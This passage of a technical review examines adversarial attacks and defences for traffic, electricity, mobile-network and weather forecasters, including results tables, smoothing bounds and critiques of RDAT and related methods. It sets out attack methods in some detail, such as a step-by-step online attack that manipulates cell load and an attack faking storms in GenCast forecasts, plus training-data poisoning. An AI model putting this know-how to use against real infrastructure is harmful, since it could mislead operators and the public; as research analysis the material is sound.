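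$$(1+\alpha)\left(f_\theta(X') - \frac{Y + \alpha f^{\text{teacher}}(X)}{1+\alpha}\right)^2$$

The student's training target is therefore a blend of about 71% true traffic and 29% the teacher's clean forecast. If the true speed was 55 km/h and the teacher predicted 60, the target is 56.4. Real speeds fluctuate randomly in ways no forecaster can predict, and the teacher's forecasts are smoother, so the blend is a steadier target. That could well make training more stable for reasons that have little to do with forgetting. Liu, Zhang and Liu don't test for forgetting directly, which would mean attacking the sensors from earlier epochs and checking whether the error had risen again.

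### The results

Liu, Zhang and Liu trained every defence with 10% of sensors altered and tested it with 20%, keeping $\varepsilon$ at half the data's range. The table gives Graph WaveNet's MAE and its standard deviation over five runs, in mph for PEMS-BAY and vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4. GraphAT is adversarial training designed for graph data.

| Training | PEMS-BAY: no attack | Random sensors | Saliency | PeMS-D4: no attack | Random sensors | Saliency |
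|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78 ± 0.05 | 6.42 ± 0.82 | 7.82 ± 0.74 | 22.4 ± 0.5 | 84.8 ± 8.1 | 106.2 ± 13.6 |
| Adversarial, random sensors | 1.89 ± 0.15 | 2.19 ± 0.15 | 2.20 ± 0.15 | 23.7 ± 1.0 | 26.2 ± 1.3 | 28.1 ± 1.2 |
| Adversarial, saliency | 1.94 ± 0.13 | 2.19 ± 0.12 | 2.23 ± 0.15 | 24.7 ± 2.5 | 27.8 ± 2.4 | 27.5 ± 1.5 |
| Mixup | 1.98 ± 0.13 | 2.22 ± 0.13 | 2.30 ± 0.13 | 24.4 ± 0.6 | 27.3 ± 0.6 | 29.1 ± 1.0 |
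| TRADES | 1.82 ± 0.17 | 2.36 ± 0.32 | 2.94 ± 0.65 | 22.2 ± 1.1 | 30.1 ± 1.6 | 37.2 ± 0.7 |
| GraphAT | 2.02 ± 0.31 | 2.35 ± 0.39 | 2.32 ± 0.37 | 24.2 ± 2.6 | 26.6 ± 1.8 | 29.2 ± 3.3 |
| RDAT | 1.80 ± 0.08 | 2.02 ± 0.06 | 2.09 ± 0.07 | 24.4 ± 1.7 | 25.7 ± 1.0 | 27.5 ± 1.0 |

Every defence removes most of the damage. Liu, Zhang and Liu emphasise that, compared with no defence, RDAT reduces the error under the random attack by 68.6% on PEMS-BAY and 69.7% on PeMS-D4. Ordinary adversarial training with random sensors reduces it by 65.8% and 69.1%. Under the saliency attack, ordinary adversarial training achieves 98% of RDAT's improvement on PEMS-BAY and 99% on PeMS-D4.

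The next table compares RDAT with ordinary adversarial training. A positive difference means RDAT did better. The differences come from the unrounded figures, and the standard error assumes that the five runs of each method were independent.

| Test | Difference in MAE | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY, no attack | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| PEMS-BAY, random sensors | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| PEMS-BAY, saliency | 0.10 | 0.07 |
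| PeMS-D4, no attack | −0.79 | 0.90 |
| PeMS-D4, random sensors | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| PeMS-D4, saliency | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Only the result for random sensors on PEMS-BAY exceeds twice its standard error. The attacks that choose sensors by PageRank, betweenness or number of links give similar ratios on that dataset, between 2.3 and 2.4, but these tests use the same trained models, so they don't add much independent evidence. RDAT probably has a small advantage on PEMS-BAY, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 mph. There is no good evidence of an advantage on PeMS-D4, where RDAT and adversarial training with the older saliency method both reach 27.54 vehicles under the saliency attack.

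Part of RDAT's lead on PEMS-BAY also comes from its slightly lower error on clean data. The saliency attack adds 0.31 mph to the error of the ordinary adversarially trained model and 0.30 mph to RDAT's, so the two are about equally sensitive to it.

The gap may be wider under heavier attack. Liu, Zhang and Liu also tested attacks that altered 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the sensors. At 100%, they report an improvement over the other defences of 14% on PEMS-BAY and 2.9% on PeMS-D4. An attacker who controls every sensor in the region is hard to imagine, though, and could do more harm in simpler ways.

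### The ablation

Liu, Zhang and Liu compared five versions of RDAT to find out which parts matter. The first attacked a fixed set of sensors chosen by their number of links, the second attacked random sensors, and the third chose sensors by saliency. The fourth used the policy network without self-distillation, and the fifth was the complete method. They report that removing any component made performance significantly worse and that the fixed selection did particularly badly.

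The result for fixed selection is plausible, and it supports changing which sensors are attacked during training. The evidence for the policy network and the distillation is weaker. These two components distinguish the complete method from training on random sensors, and in the main results they improve accuracy on PEMS-BAY by only 0.10 to 0.18 mph. The random version has a standard deviation of about 0.15 mph, so five runs are too few to determine how much of this small gain comes from each component.

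Liu, Zhang and Liu also credit self-distillation with making the results more consistent. They report this backwards, writing that removing distillation reduced the standard deviation by 60% on PEMS-BAY and 27% on PeMS-D4. If they mean that adding it did so, the evidence is still thin, because a standard deviation from five runs is a rough estimate. If two methods had the same true spread, the first would still come out at least 60% less variable than the second about one time in 20, and at least 27% less variable more than a quarter of the time.

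### ASTGCN and STGCN

The defence works less well on other forecasters. In an appendix, Liu, Zhang and Liu repeated the tests on PeMS-D4 with ASTGCN and STGCN. The figures are MAEs in vehicles per five minutes.

| Forecaster and training | No attack | Random sensors | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTGCN, ordinary | 27.3 ± 1.2 | 111.9 ± 5.5 | 120.2 ± 14.1 |
| ASTGCN, adversarial, random sensors | 34.7 ± 1.8 | 60.9 ± 3.6 | 69.6 ± 3.5 |
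| ASTGCN, RDAT | 35.0 ± 3.9 | 57.2 ± 4.5 | 71.8 ± 4.9 |
| STGCN, ordinary | 27.9 ± 0.5 | 88.6 ± 4.1 | 86.1 ± 7.4 |
| STGCN, adversarial, random sensors | 33.3 ± 3.9 | 39.8 ± 5.6 | 50.6 ± 11.2 |
| STGCN, RDAT | 34.3 ± 5.9 | 41.5 ± 10.2 | 45.0 ± 9.9 |

Adversarial training leaves ASTGCN with an error of about 70 under the saliency attack, two and a half times its original clean error. RDAT has a lower error than ordinary adversarial training in two of the four comparisons under attack and a higher error in the other two, but none of the differences reaches twice its standard error. On ASTGCN, adversarial training with saliency-chosen victims has an error of 71.6 under the saliency attack, about the same as RDAT's, and a much lower clean error (29.6 against 35.0).

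The saliency figure for the undefended STGCN is doubtful. The figure, its standard deviation and its RMSE all match those for betweenness to four decimal places, so someone probably copied one entry over the other.

Liu, Zhang and Liu suggest that Graph WaveNet benefits more because it learns its own links between sensors and can give less weight to vulnerable ones. This could explain the difference from STGCN, which relies on the road graph. It is less convincing for ASTGCN, which gained least from the defence even though its attention also adjusts how much each sensor counts. The 2022 attack on ASTGCN seemed to affect mainly the forecasts of the altered sensors. The model may therefore base each forecast largely on the sensor's own readings, which would leave it with little other information when those readings are false.

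### The price on ordinary days

Adversarial training makes these models' forecasts less accurate even when no one attacks. Ordinary adversarial training raises Graph WaveNet's error on clean data by 6% on both PEMS-BAY and PeMS-D4, while RDAT raises it by 1% on PEMS-BAY and 9% on PeMS-D4. Either method raises the error of ASTGCN and STGCN by between 20% and 28%.

Whether this is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Let $c$ be the extra error on a clean forecast and $s$ the error that the defence saves on an attacked one. The defence lowers the average error only if the share of forecasts under attack is greater than

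$$\frac{c}{c+s}$$

For Graph WaveNet on PeMS-D4, ordinary adversarial training raises the clean error by 1.24 vehicles and cuts the error under the saliency attack by 78.1. It therefore lowers the average error only if more than 1.6% of forecasts are attacked, or about 23 minutes a day. The threshold for RDAT is 2.5%, or 36 minutes. For ASTGCN with ordinary adversarial training it is almost 13%, so an attacker would have to control a fifth of the sensors for three hours every day. Average error can understate the value of the training, because one large error during the morning peak can do more harm than a slightly worse forecast all year. Still, on present evidence, few operators of ASTGCN would accept the higher clean error in exchange for this protection.

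The extra error on clean data might be easier to accept if adversarial training also protected against broken sensors, which are surely more common than hacked ones. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) tested this on the TSFusion forecaster. It found that adversarial training made the model slightly more robust to random noise in the readings, but found no significant evidence that it helped with missing data.

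### How hard the defended models were to attack

An attack computed for one model may do little damage to another, so a defence would look better than it is if researchers tested it with false readings computed on the undefended forecaster. Liu, Zhang and Liu state that they ran the tests in the white-box setting, which implies that they computed a new attack for each defended model from that model's own gradients, though they don't say so.

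The attacks took five steps of 0.1, the same as in training, and Zhang's tests on undefended forecasters suggest that this is too few. How much more damage a longer attack would do to a defended model is unknown, but *DAT* reports results for image classifiers that give a sense of the possible size. An adversarially trained classifier got 56.9% of images right under a single-step attack, 51.3% under PGD with 20 steps and 50.9% with 100 steps. AutoAttack, which combines several different attacks, reduced this to 47.6%, so beyond 20 steps, changing the method lowered accuracy more than adding steps did.

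Zhang lists RDAT, TRADES and ordinary adversarial training as defences that have not been tested against an adaptive attacker, one who designs the attack around the defence. This criticism is only partly fair for adversarial training, which adds no filter or detector for an attacker to get around. PGD on the defended model's own gradients therefore already takes most of the defence into account. The tests still lack a thorough search, with more steps, several random starting points and different step sizes.

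On PEMS-BAY, ordinary adversarial training shrinks the saliency attack's lead over the random attack from 1.40 mph to less than 0.01 mph. The defended model may no longer depend on any particular sensors, which would be a success. Alternatively, it may still depend on particular sensors that can no longer be identified from its gradients. An attack that needs no gradients, such as the SPSA method of Zhu and colleagues, could distinguish between these explanations.

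Liu, Zhang and Liu trained the policy network to find sensors that do more damage when attacked than the most salient ones, but they used it only for the defence. In the final tests, the attacker chose sensors at random or by PageRank, betweenness, number of links or saliency. If the policy network works as intended, letting the attacker use it would have been a stronger test, because its selections should hurt the defended models more than any of these.

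The size of the changes may also have made the attacks easier to defend against. Unless a gradient is exactly zero, five steps of 0.1 up or down change a reading by 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 in either direction, which is 7, 21 or 35 mph on a 70 mph scale. A forecaster trained on thousands of such windows could learn to discount any sensor that suddenly departs from its neighbours or leaves the possible range. This would explain how the error stays near 2 mph when a fifth of the sensors report false speeds, and it would fit Zhang's later finding that RDAT gives little protection when false readings look like a real traffic jam. A simple filter that replaces outliers with the median of nearby sensors might achieve much of the same effect, but neither Liu, Liu and Jiang nor Liu, Zhang and Liu compared their defences with one.

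## Forecasters outside road traffic, 2020–2026

Adversarial training made some traffic forecasters much harder to attack in tests, but it doesn't guarantee that a better attack would fail. Researchers forecasting electricity use, share prices and web traffic have averaged forecasts over many noisy copies of the input to try to prove limits on the damage an attack can do. The proofs are sound in outline, but they cover much smaller changes than those in the traffic attacks. Work on mobile networks accounts for a constraint missing from the traffic experiments, which is that an attacker can't change a reading the operator has already received. Weather models take so many inputs that changes no bigger than ordinary measurement noise can produce a false hurricane forecast.

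### Gradients through sampled forecasts

Probabilistic forecasters return a range of possible values with their probabilities, whereas the traffic forecasters described so far return a single number for each sensor and time step. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked forecasters modelled on DeepAR, which Amazon includes in its SageMaker machine-learning toolkit. DeepAR is recurrent, like DCRNN. At each step it computes the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, draws a random value from it, and feeds that value back as if it were the next reading. Each run produces one possible future, and the forecast is the average over thousands of runs.

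The attacker chooses a quantity to distort, $\chi(y)$, such as a share's return over ten days, and a false target $t$ for its average. The attack then looks for a change $\delta$ that is small but brings the forecast close to the target:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\| + c\,\phi\big(\mathbb{E}[\chi(y)],\, t\big)$$

Here $\phi$ measures the distance to the target and $c$ sets its importance relative to the size of the change.

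The gradient is hard to compute because changing the readings also changes the distribution from which the model draws its samples. One solution is the score-function method, the same idea as the REINFORCE rule that trains RDAT's policy network. It weights each sampled future $y^l$ by how a change in the input would affect its probability:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}[\chi(y)] \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \chi(y^l)\,\nabla_\delta \log q(y^l \mid x+\delta)$$

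The alternative, reparametrisation, separates the randomness from the model. Each draw becomes $y_i = \mu_i + \eta_i\sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the model's mean and standard deviation and $\eta_i$ is a random number fixed in advance. A sampled future is then a deterministic function of the readings, and the attacker can differentiate it step by step, including the feedback.

In the row of three sensors, suppose B's forecast is now a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 km/h and a mean of 0.6 times B's reading plus 0.2 times each neighbour's, and that all readings are 60 km/h. The correct gradient with respect to B's reading is 0.6. Reparametrisation gives 0.6 for every sample. The score-function method gives $12\eta + 0.6\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the sample's standard normal noise, so the estimate is 12.6 when $\eta = 1$ and −11.4 when $\eta = -1$. These estimates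 average 0.6, but the attacker would need about 40,000 of them to bring the standard error to 10% of the gradient. Subtracting the mean forecast of 60 from each sample first would reduce that to about 200. The published formula doesn't include this subtraction, so the comparison may somewhat understate how well the score-function method can work, especially for electricity, where the quantity under attack is far from zero.

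In tests on S&P 500 share prices, reparametrisation changed the model's buy or sell decision in 16% more cases at the same attack size. Dang-Nhu and colleagues also attacked a trading strategy that buys the shares with the highest predicted return and sells those with the lowest. The attack turned the strategy's profit into a loss with changes equivalent to 1.6% on one price, or about 0.1% on each of the 241 daily prices in the input.

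The small percentages show how sensitive the model is, but they are little help in judging how easily someone could manipulate a market. The trading attack sets its target using the true future return, which nobody knows in advance. It also changes prices going back almost a year, although a real attacker could influence only the latest one. Dang-Nhu and colleagues imagine a trader who moves prices by buying and selling, but those trades would also affect later prices, which the test holds fixed.

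The electricity test is closer to a grey-box attack, because the target is 0.5 or 1.5 times the model's clean forecast. The model predicted a household's next 24 hours from the previous 168. Changes equivalent to 7.7% on every reading lowered the forecast for the 18th hour by at least 20% in 70% of cases.

### Altering the other series

DeepAR forecasts each series from its own past. DeepVAR, a related model, forecasts several series together, so false values in one can affect the forecast for another. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker could exploit this without altering the target series, for example by changing series A and C to lower the forecast for series B.

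Their simpler attack, which they call deterministic, runs PGD on all the series, adds up the changes to each, and keeps only the changes to the few series with the largest totals, always excluding the target series. Discarding most of the changes weakened the traffic attacks of Liu, Liu and Jiang. A probabilistic version avoids discarding them. For each series, the attacker uses gradient descent to learn a probability of altering it and a normal distribution for the size of the changes. The number of altered series stays within the limit on average, but can exceed it in a single attack.

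The table shows the results for one electricity customer when the attacker alters the records of up to nine others. The score is the weighted quantile loss, which measures the error of the whole predicted distribution, so lower is better. At the median, it equals the absolute error divided by the true value.

| Other customers altered | Deterministic attack | Probabilistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.291 |
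| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 |

Altering five other customers' records doubles the loss under the deterministic attack and triples it under the probabilistic one. The effect of altering only one other customer's records is less certain, because the deterministic attack then raises the loss by 0.056, with error bars of about 0.2. The changes are large, up to half the highest past value, similar to the half-scale changes in the traffic attacks.

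Liu, Park and colleagues also give the attacker the benefit of hindsight. They aim once at half the clean forecast and once at double, then report whichever gives the larger error. Someone attacking a live system would have to choose before knowing the outcome. Even so, in one test, on hourly occupancy of San Francisco car lanes, the deterministic attack slightly improved the forecasts when it altered only one or three series. The loss fell from 0.228 to 0.219 and 0.215 respectively.

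An attack does more damage when the attacker knows how the model links the series. Liu, Park and colleagues computed false values for one customer on a DeepAR model, which ignores such links, and fed them to DeepVAR. The target's loss rose from 0.288 to 0.322. Values computed on DeepVAR itself raised it to 0.390, an increase three times as large.

### What smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing comes from image classification. The operator runs the forecaster many times, adding new random noise to the readings each time. The smoothed forecast is the average of the results, or all of them if the operator wants a distribution. When an attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the true and altered readings are almost indistinguishable, so the smoothed forecasts must be almost the same too, however the attacker found the change.

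For a classifier, the guarantee is that the label stays the same as long as the change to the input is below a certain size. Nearly any change to the input will move a speed forecast a little, so the guarantee can only limit how far the forecast moves.

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, measure the movement by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average gap between corresponding percentiles of the two predicted distributions. If $G(r)$ is the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most $r$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, they prove that for very small changes

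$$\frac{W_1}{\|\delta\|_2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))\big)\,dr$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The size of the attack, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. If the smoothed forecasts are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the integral equals $s$, and the forecast moves by at most $s/\sigma$ times the size of the attack. A further result covers larger changes, but it states only that some constant exists, without giving its value. Neither result limits the error itself. A smoothed forecast can be stable and still be wrong.

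In the row of three, suppose the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 km/h to every reading. B's forecast then varies with a standard deviation of

$$5\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 3.3 \text{ km/h}$$

so $s/\sigma$ is about 0.66. If the attacker changes B's reading by 15 km/h, the guarantee limits the movement of the forecast to just under 10 km/h. The actual movement is 9.

The guarantee is tight here, but smoothing has no effect. Averaged over the noise, B's forecast is still 60 km/h, and the false reading still moves it by 9 km/h, because averaging a linear forecaster gives the same forecaster. Smoothing can help only where a model reacts sharply to small differences in its input, as neural networks sometimes do.

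### The certified change beside the traffic attacks

Nobody knows in advance how sensitive a neural forecaster is, so a general guarantee has to cover the worst case. A lemma that Yoon and colleagues take from earlier work on classifiers makes this possible for any forecast with a limited range. If forecasts always lie between 0 and 70 mph and the smoothed forecast is $m$, an attack can't lower it below

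$$70\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{m}{70}\right) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

If the forecast is 60 mph and the noise is 7 mph, a tenth of the scale, the operator can be sure that the forecast stays above 55 mph only if $\|\delta\|_2$ is at most 1.9 mph. That limit allows a change of 1.9 mph to a single reading, or of 0.6 mph to each of one sensor's 12 readings.

The attacks on traffic forecasters are much larger than the certified size. Changing one sensor's 12 readings by 15 km/h each, the limit that Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun set, gives a $\|\delta\|_2$ of 32 mph, about 17 times the certified size. At full strength, the attack of Liu, Liu and Jiang changes 32 sensors by half the scale, for a total of 686 mph, or 355 times the certified size. The operator could certify larger changes by adding more noise, but matching the smaller attack would take noise of 117 mph and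 the larger one about 2,500 mph, which would leave the speeds useless to any forecaster.

Liu, Park and colleagues prove a bound for several series at once, and theirs holds for changes of any size. The probability that the forecasts fall below any chosen set of values changes by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

with $d$ the number of series. In their experiments $d$ is 10 and the noise is 10% of each reading. The bound passes 1, and so excludes nothing, once a single reading is off by 3.2%. Their own attack changes 96 readings per series by up to half the highest value. If the readings are all close to that value, altering just one series exceeds the useful range about 155 times over.

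The factor $\sqrt{d}$ isn't needed. Comparing the two distributions of noisy inputs directly gives a limit of about $0.4\,\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ for any number of series. This limit is eight times tighter in this case, but still far too loose to guarantee protection against the attack.

### Noise in training and noise in use

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, using data on exchange rates, electricity use and lane occupancy, and daily series from a forecasting competition. Smoothing reduced the error in most cases under moderate and strong attacks, but sometimes made forecasts slightly worse under weak ones. Training the model on noisy data, which carries no provable guarantee, tended to help much more at every attack strength, and often improved forecasts on clean data too. Combining the two gave the best results in some tests with strong attacks. Smoothing adds little computation,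 since a model that forecasts by sampling has to run many times anyway.

Liu, Park and colleagues smoothed a model that they had already trained on noisy data, so the effect of smoothing can be separated from that of training on noise. They also tried a form of adversarial training, the mini-max defence, which alternates between training the probabilistic attack and training the forecaster. Each entry gives the weighted quantile loss without an attack and under the deterministic attack at its highest setting, where it can alter every series except the targets. The taxi data are counts of rides in New York, and the Wikipedia data are counts of page views.

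| Data | Undefended | Noise in training | Noise in training, then smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.285 → 0.828 | 0.229 → 0.841 | 0.218 → 0.833 | 0.215 → 0.750 |
| Lane occupancy | 0.228 → 0.464 | 0.157 → 0.406 | 0.153 → 0.424 | 0.184 → 0.197 |
| Taxi | 1.214 → 2.561 | 1.214 → 2.553 | 1.257 → 2.542 | 1.045 → 2.237 |
| Wikipedia | 0.165 → 0.628 | 0.087 → 0.436 | 0.080 → 0.445 | 0.233 → 0.219 |

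Smoothing changes the noise-trained model's loss under attack by less than 0.02 on every dataset, and raises it on two of the four. On the electricity dataset, neither kind of noise gives any protection against an attack this strong.

The mini-max defence has the lowest loss under attack on all four datasets, although on Wikipedia it also raises the loss on clean data by about 40%. Its advantage on electricity depends on the choice of score. Under the same attack, the average relative error of the point forecast is higher with the mini-max defence (1.25) than with no defence (1.01).

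### Readings that the attacker can't take back

All the attacks above compute changes to a whole window of past values, and the traffic attack of Liu, Liu and Jiang recomputes them for every new window. *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity*, by Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, presents an attack designed for a live system. In that setting, successive windows share most of their values, and the attacker can't change a value once the system has used it and doesn't know the future load.

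Experiments that recompute an attack for each input window can overstate its effect, because consecutive windows share readings that a real attacker has already reported and can no longer change. Suppose a forecaster predicts 1.5 times the newest reading minus 0.5 times the one before. Traffic moves at 60 km/h, and an attacker who can change each reading by up to 15 km/h wants to fake a jam. The lowest forecast comes from reporting 75 and then 45, which gives 67.5 − 37.5 = 30 km/h. Five minutes later, the same attack again requires 75 followed by 45, but the attacker has already reported the earlier reading as 45. The attacker can now change only the newest reading, so the lowest possible forecast is 67.5 − 22.5 = 45 km/h. An experiment that recomputes both readings every time would show a forecast 30 km/h too low at every step, while a real attacker could keep it only 15 km/h too low.

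An attacker who only wants large errors could cause larger ones by alternating reports of 45 and 75 km/h. The forecasts would alternate between 30 and 90 km/h, each wrong by 30 km/h, but an operator would surely notice. Being unable to change past readings is therefore a greater obstacle to an attacker who needs the false forecasts to be steady and believable.

Yoon and colleagues studied a similar setting in 2022. They added one false value, between 0.1 and 10 times the true value, to the end of a series and compared the forecasts made before and after adding it. The undefended model's forecasts changed more when the false value was further from the true one, and adding noise during training reduced this effect. The test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that ignored all new data would get a perfect score.

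### Mobile-network capacity

Mobile operators use forecasts to decide how much capacity to reserve at each cell, the area that one antenna serves. Too much capacity wastes money, while too little can breach service agreements, so the forecaster aims somewhat above the expected load. On a scale where the peak load is about 1, Miermont and colleagues use a loss that depends on $z$, the reserved capacity minus the actual load:

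$$\ell(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.1z & \text{if } z \le 0 \\ 1 - 10z & \text{if } 0 < z \le 0.1 \\ z - 0.1 & \text{if } z > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

Any shortfall costs about 1, however small it is, and a margin of 0.1 costs nothing.

The attacker changes only the newest load value, in these steps:

1. Estimate the load in the next interval.
2. Query the operator's model, or a surrogate, with the newest value unchanged, raised by $\varepsilon$ and lowered by $\varepsilon$.
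3. Compute the loss for each of the three forecasts, using the estimated load in place of the true one.
4. Make the change that gives the highest loss, or none if neither change would raise it.

The attacker can follow a cell's load by listening to unencrypted control signals. They can raise the load by generating traffic with phones or other devices, and lower it by disconnecting devices that normally transmit all the time. The operator then correctly measures a load that the attacker has manipulated. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 means adding or removing a tenth of the cell's peak traffic, which would take many devices in a busy city.

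The attacker has to know roughly what the load will be, because the loss penalises a shortfall much more than waste. If the forecast leaves a margin of 0.12, lowering it by 0.13 causes a shortfall and raises the loss from 0.02 to 1. If the margin is 0.30, the same reduction only reduces waste, and the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.07, so the attacker should raise the forecast instead.

Miermont and colleagues tested the attack on 25 cells in central Milan, with a load value every ten minutes, and on 30 cells from a 5G dataset with hourly values. Each model used six values to predict the next one. They simulated the attacker's estimate by adding random noise to the true future load, and describe the results as an upper limit for an estimate of that accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the more accurate of two estimates, the average loss in Milan rose from 0.13 to 0.31, and the share of intervals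 with a shortfall rose from 2.9% to 10.5%. In the 5G data, the loss rose from 0.13 to 0.23 and the share of intervals with a shortfall from 2.3% to 4.4%.

The attack shifted the forecasts by similar amounts in both datasets, 21% and 17% on average. It did more harm in Milan because more of the forecasts there were just above the actual load, where a small downward shift causes a shortfall. The harm from an attack can therefore differ considerably between two forecasters with the same clean loss and almost the same sensitivity to false inputs.

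In Milan, the attack multiplied the loss by 2.4 using an estimate of the future load, and would have multiplied it by 3.1 using the true load. It therefore achieved about two-thirds of the possible increase with the estimate. Knowing the true future mattered much less for the attack by Liu, Liu and Jiang, because that attack made far larger changes.

After the attack stops, the false values remain in the window for five more forecasts. The damage is greatest in the first forecast, still noticeable in the second, and fades after that. The attack was designed to spoil only the next forecast, so one designed to spoil later forecasts too might do more lasting harm. Miermont and colleagues did not test an attack that rewrites the whole window, so their results don't show how much weaker the attack is because it can't change past values.

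They suggest defending against attacks by making the load harder to observe, adding adversarial examples to the training data, and monitoring for manipulated values. They note that research on detecting attacks on time series began with the gradient-sign attack and its iterative form, then extended to classifiers and, more recently, to large language models applied to time series.

### Weather

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) present what they describe as the first attack on an AI weather model. They attack GenCast, a Google model that was then the most accurate of its kind. GenCast represents the atmosphere as a grid of points around the globe, each with values such as temperature, wind speed and pressure.

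GenCast is a diffusion model. To predict the next state of the atmosphere, it starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the current state and the one before. It then uses the result as the current state and repeats the process to forecast further ahead. Because the starting noise is random, each run gives a different forecast, and a set of runs shows the range of possible weather.

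An attacker would need a gradient through every noise-removal step of every forecast step, which takes too much computation. Imgrund and colleagues approximate the process with fewer steps, at progressively lower noise levels, and compute the gradient through those. Including both high and low noise levels keeps the optimisation stable.

The attacker chooses a region and a quantity to target. To fake a storm over London, for example, the attack selects the grid points between 51° and 52° north and between 1° west and 1° east, and maximises the lowest forecast wind speed among them. After each change, a projection adjusts the false values so that the changes to each variable average zero and have a standard deviation below the natural variation in the data.

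Changing 0.1% of the measurements was enough to produce false forecasts of extreme events that would trigger warnings, including heavy rain, hurricane-force winds and heat waves. A single polar-orbiting satellite contributes more than that share of the measurements, and nearly a hundred such satellites are in operation. The attack could also hide real events. In one case, it moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted path so that it missed New Orleans.

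The linear argument behind the gradient-sign attack probably explains why such small changes have this effect when everyday measurement errors of the same size do not. Random errors mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Coordinated changes all push the forecast in the same direction, so their effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With a million inputs of equal weight, coordinated changes have about 1,000 times the effect of typical random errors of the same size. Requiring the changes to average zero doesn't prevent this, as long as some inputs raise the target quantity and others lower it.

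The assumption that the attacker has the model is more plausible for weather forecasting than for traffic forecasting, because developers of the leading AI weather models generally publish them. Weather data come from satellites, aircraft, ships and ground stations in many countries, and Imgrund and colleagues point out that a satellite operator could be the attacker.

It is harder to assume that an attacker can change the grid. The attack alters the values that GenCast receives, but weather services produce those values by combining satellite measurements with measurements from other sources and an earlier short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues allow for this by limiting how many values the attacker changes and by how much. An attacker who controlled a satellite would still have to find raw measurements that produce the desired grid values after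 assimilation.

The attack also chooses its changes to the current and previous states together. In live use, the attacker would have to submit false data for the earlier state before seeing the later one, a restriction that Miermont and colleagues built into their attack. A good short-range forecast of the later state might make up for much of this disadvantage, and the weather changes slowly enough for such forecasts to be accurate.

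Imgrund and colleagues found that even under theoretically ideal conditions, detection caught fewer than 3.1% of the attacks. They note that no weather model yet has a proof of robustness, and they recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless operators can fully trust the sources of their data.

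## Corrupting the training data, 2022–2025

An evasion attack on a traffic forecaster wears off within about an hour after the attacker stops, as the false readings drop out of the input window. Poisoning lasts longer. Operators retrain their forecasters on new readings because traffic patterns change over the years, and false readings among them can shape the new model until the operator retrains without them. In tests on Californian traffic data, researchers planted a pattern in the training records that made forecasters predict a chosen bump in traffic whenever the pattern reappeared. Two anomaly detectors were little better than chance at finding the altered records.

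Zhu and colleagues recommended frequent model updates against evasion, but these also give poisoned readings more chances to enter the model, so they are safe only if the operator can trust the new data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, point out that much traffic data now comes from phones and vehicles, so a malicious user can contribute false records without breaking into any system.

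A false reading in the training data changes both a forecaster's inputs and the values it learns to predict. If a model uses 12 readings to forecast the next 12, each reading is an input in 12 training windows and part of the correct answer in 12 others. By contrast, altering a photograph in an image dataset leaves its label unchanged.

### The attacker moves first

In adversarial training, the operator chooses the parameters and the attacker responds. Poisoning reverses the order, because the attacker alters the data and the operator then trains on it:

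$$\max_{X'}\; A\big(\theta^*(X')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(X') = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t L\big(f_\theta(X'_t),\, Y'_t\big)$$

$A$ measures what the attacker wants, such as a large forecast error on later traffic. $Y'$ has a prime because the altered readings also serve as training targets. A limit on the size of the changes applies as before.

Testing a candidate $X'$ exactly would mean training the forecaster again from the beginning. For simple models, Wang and colleagues give the standard shortcut, which computes how the trained parameters would shift if one reading $x$ changed slightly:

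$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

$H$ is the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters.

Suppose an operator predicts a sensor's next deviation from normal speed by multiplying its current deviation by a weight $w$. In the first of two training examples, a speed 10 km/h above normal is followed by one 8 km/h above. In the second, a speed 10 km/h below normal is followed by one 8 km/h below. Least squares gives $w = 0.8$. By the formula, raising the last of these four speeds by 1 km/h changes $w$ by −10/200, or −0.05. An attacker who raises it by 15 km/h therefore cuts $w$ to 0.05, so current traffic barely affects the forecast.

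Making the same change to one of 1,000 such examples lowers $w$ by only 0.0015. Altering 30 of them, or 3%, lowers it to 0.755, which shifts the forecast by less than half a km/h for a road running 10 km/h below normal. A model with one weight has to fit all its data with that weight, so the many correct records limit the effect of the few false ones. A neural network has enough parameters to learn the false records as a special case, and a backdoor exploits this.

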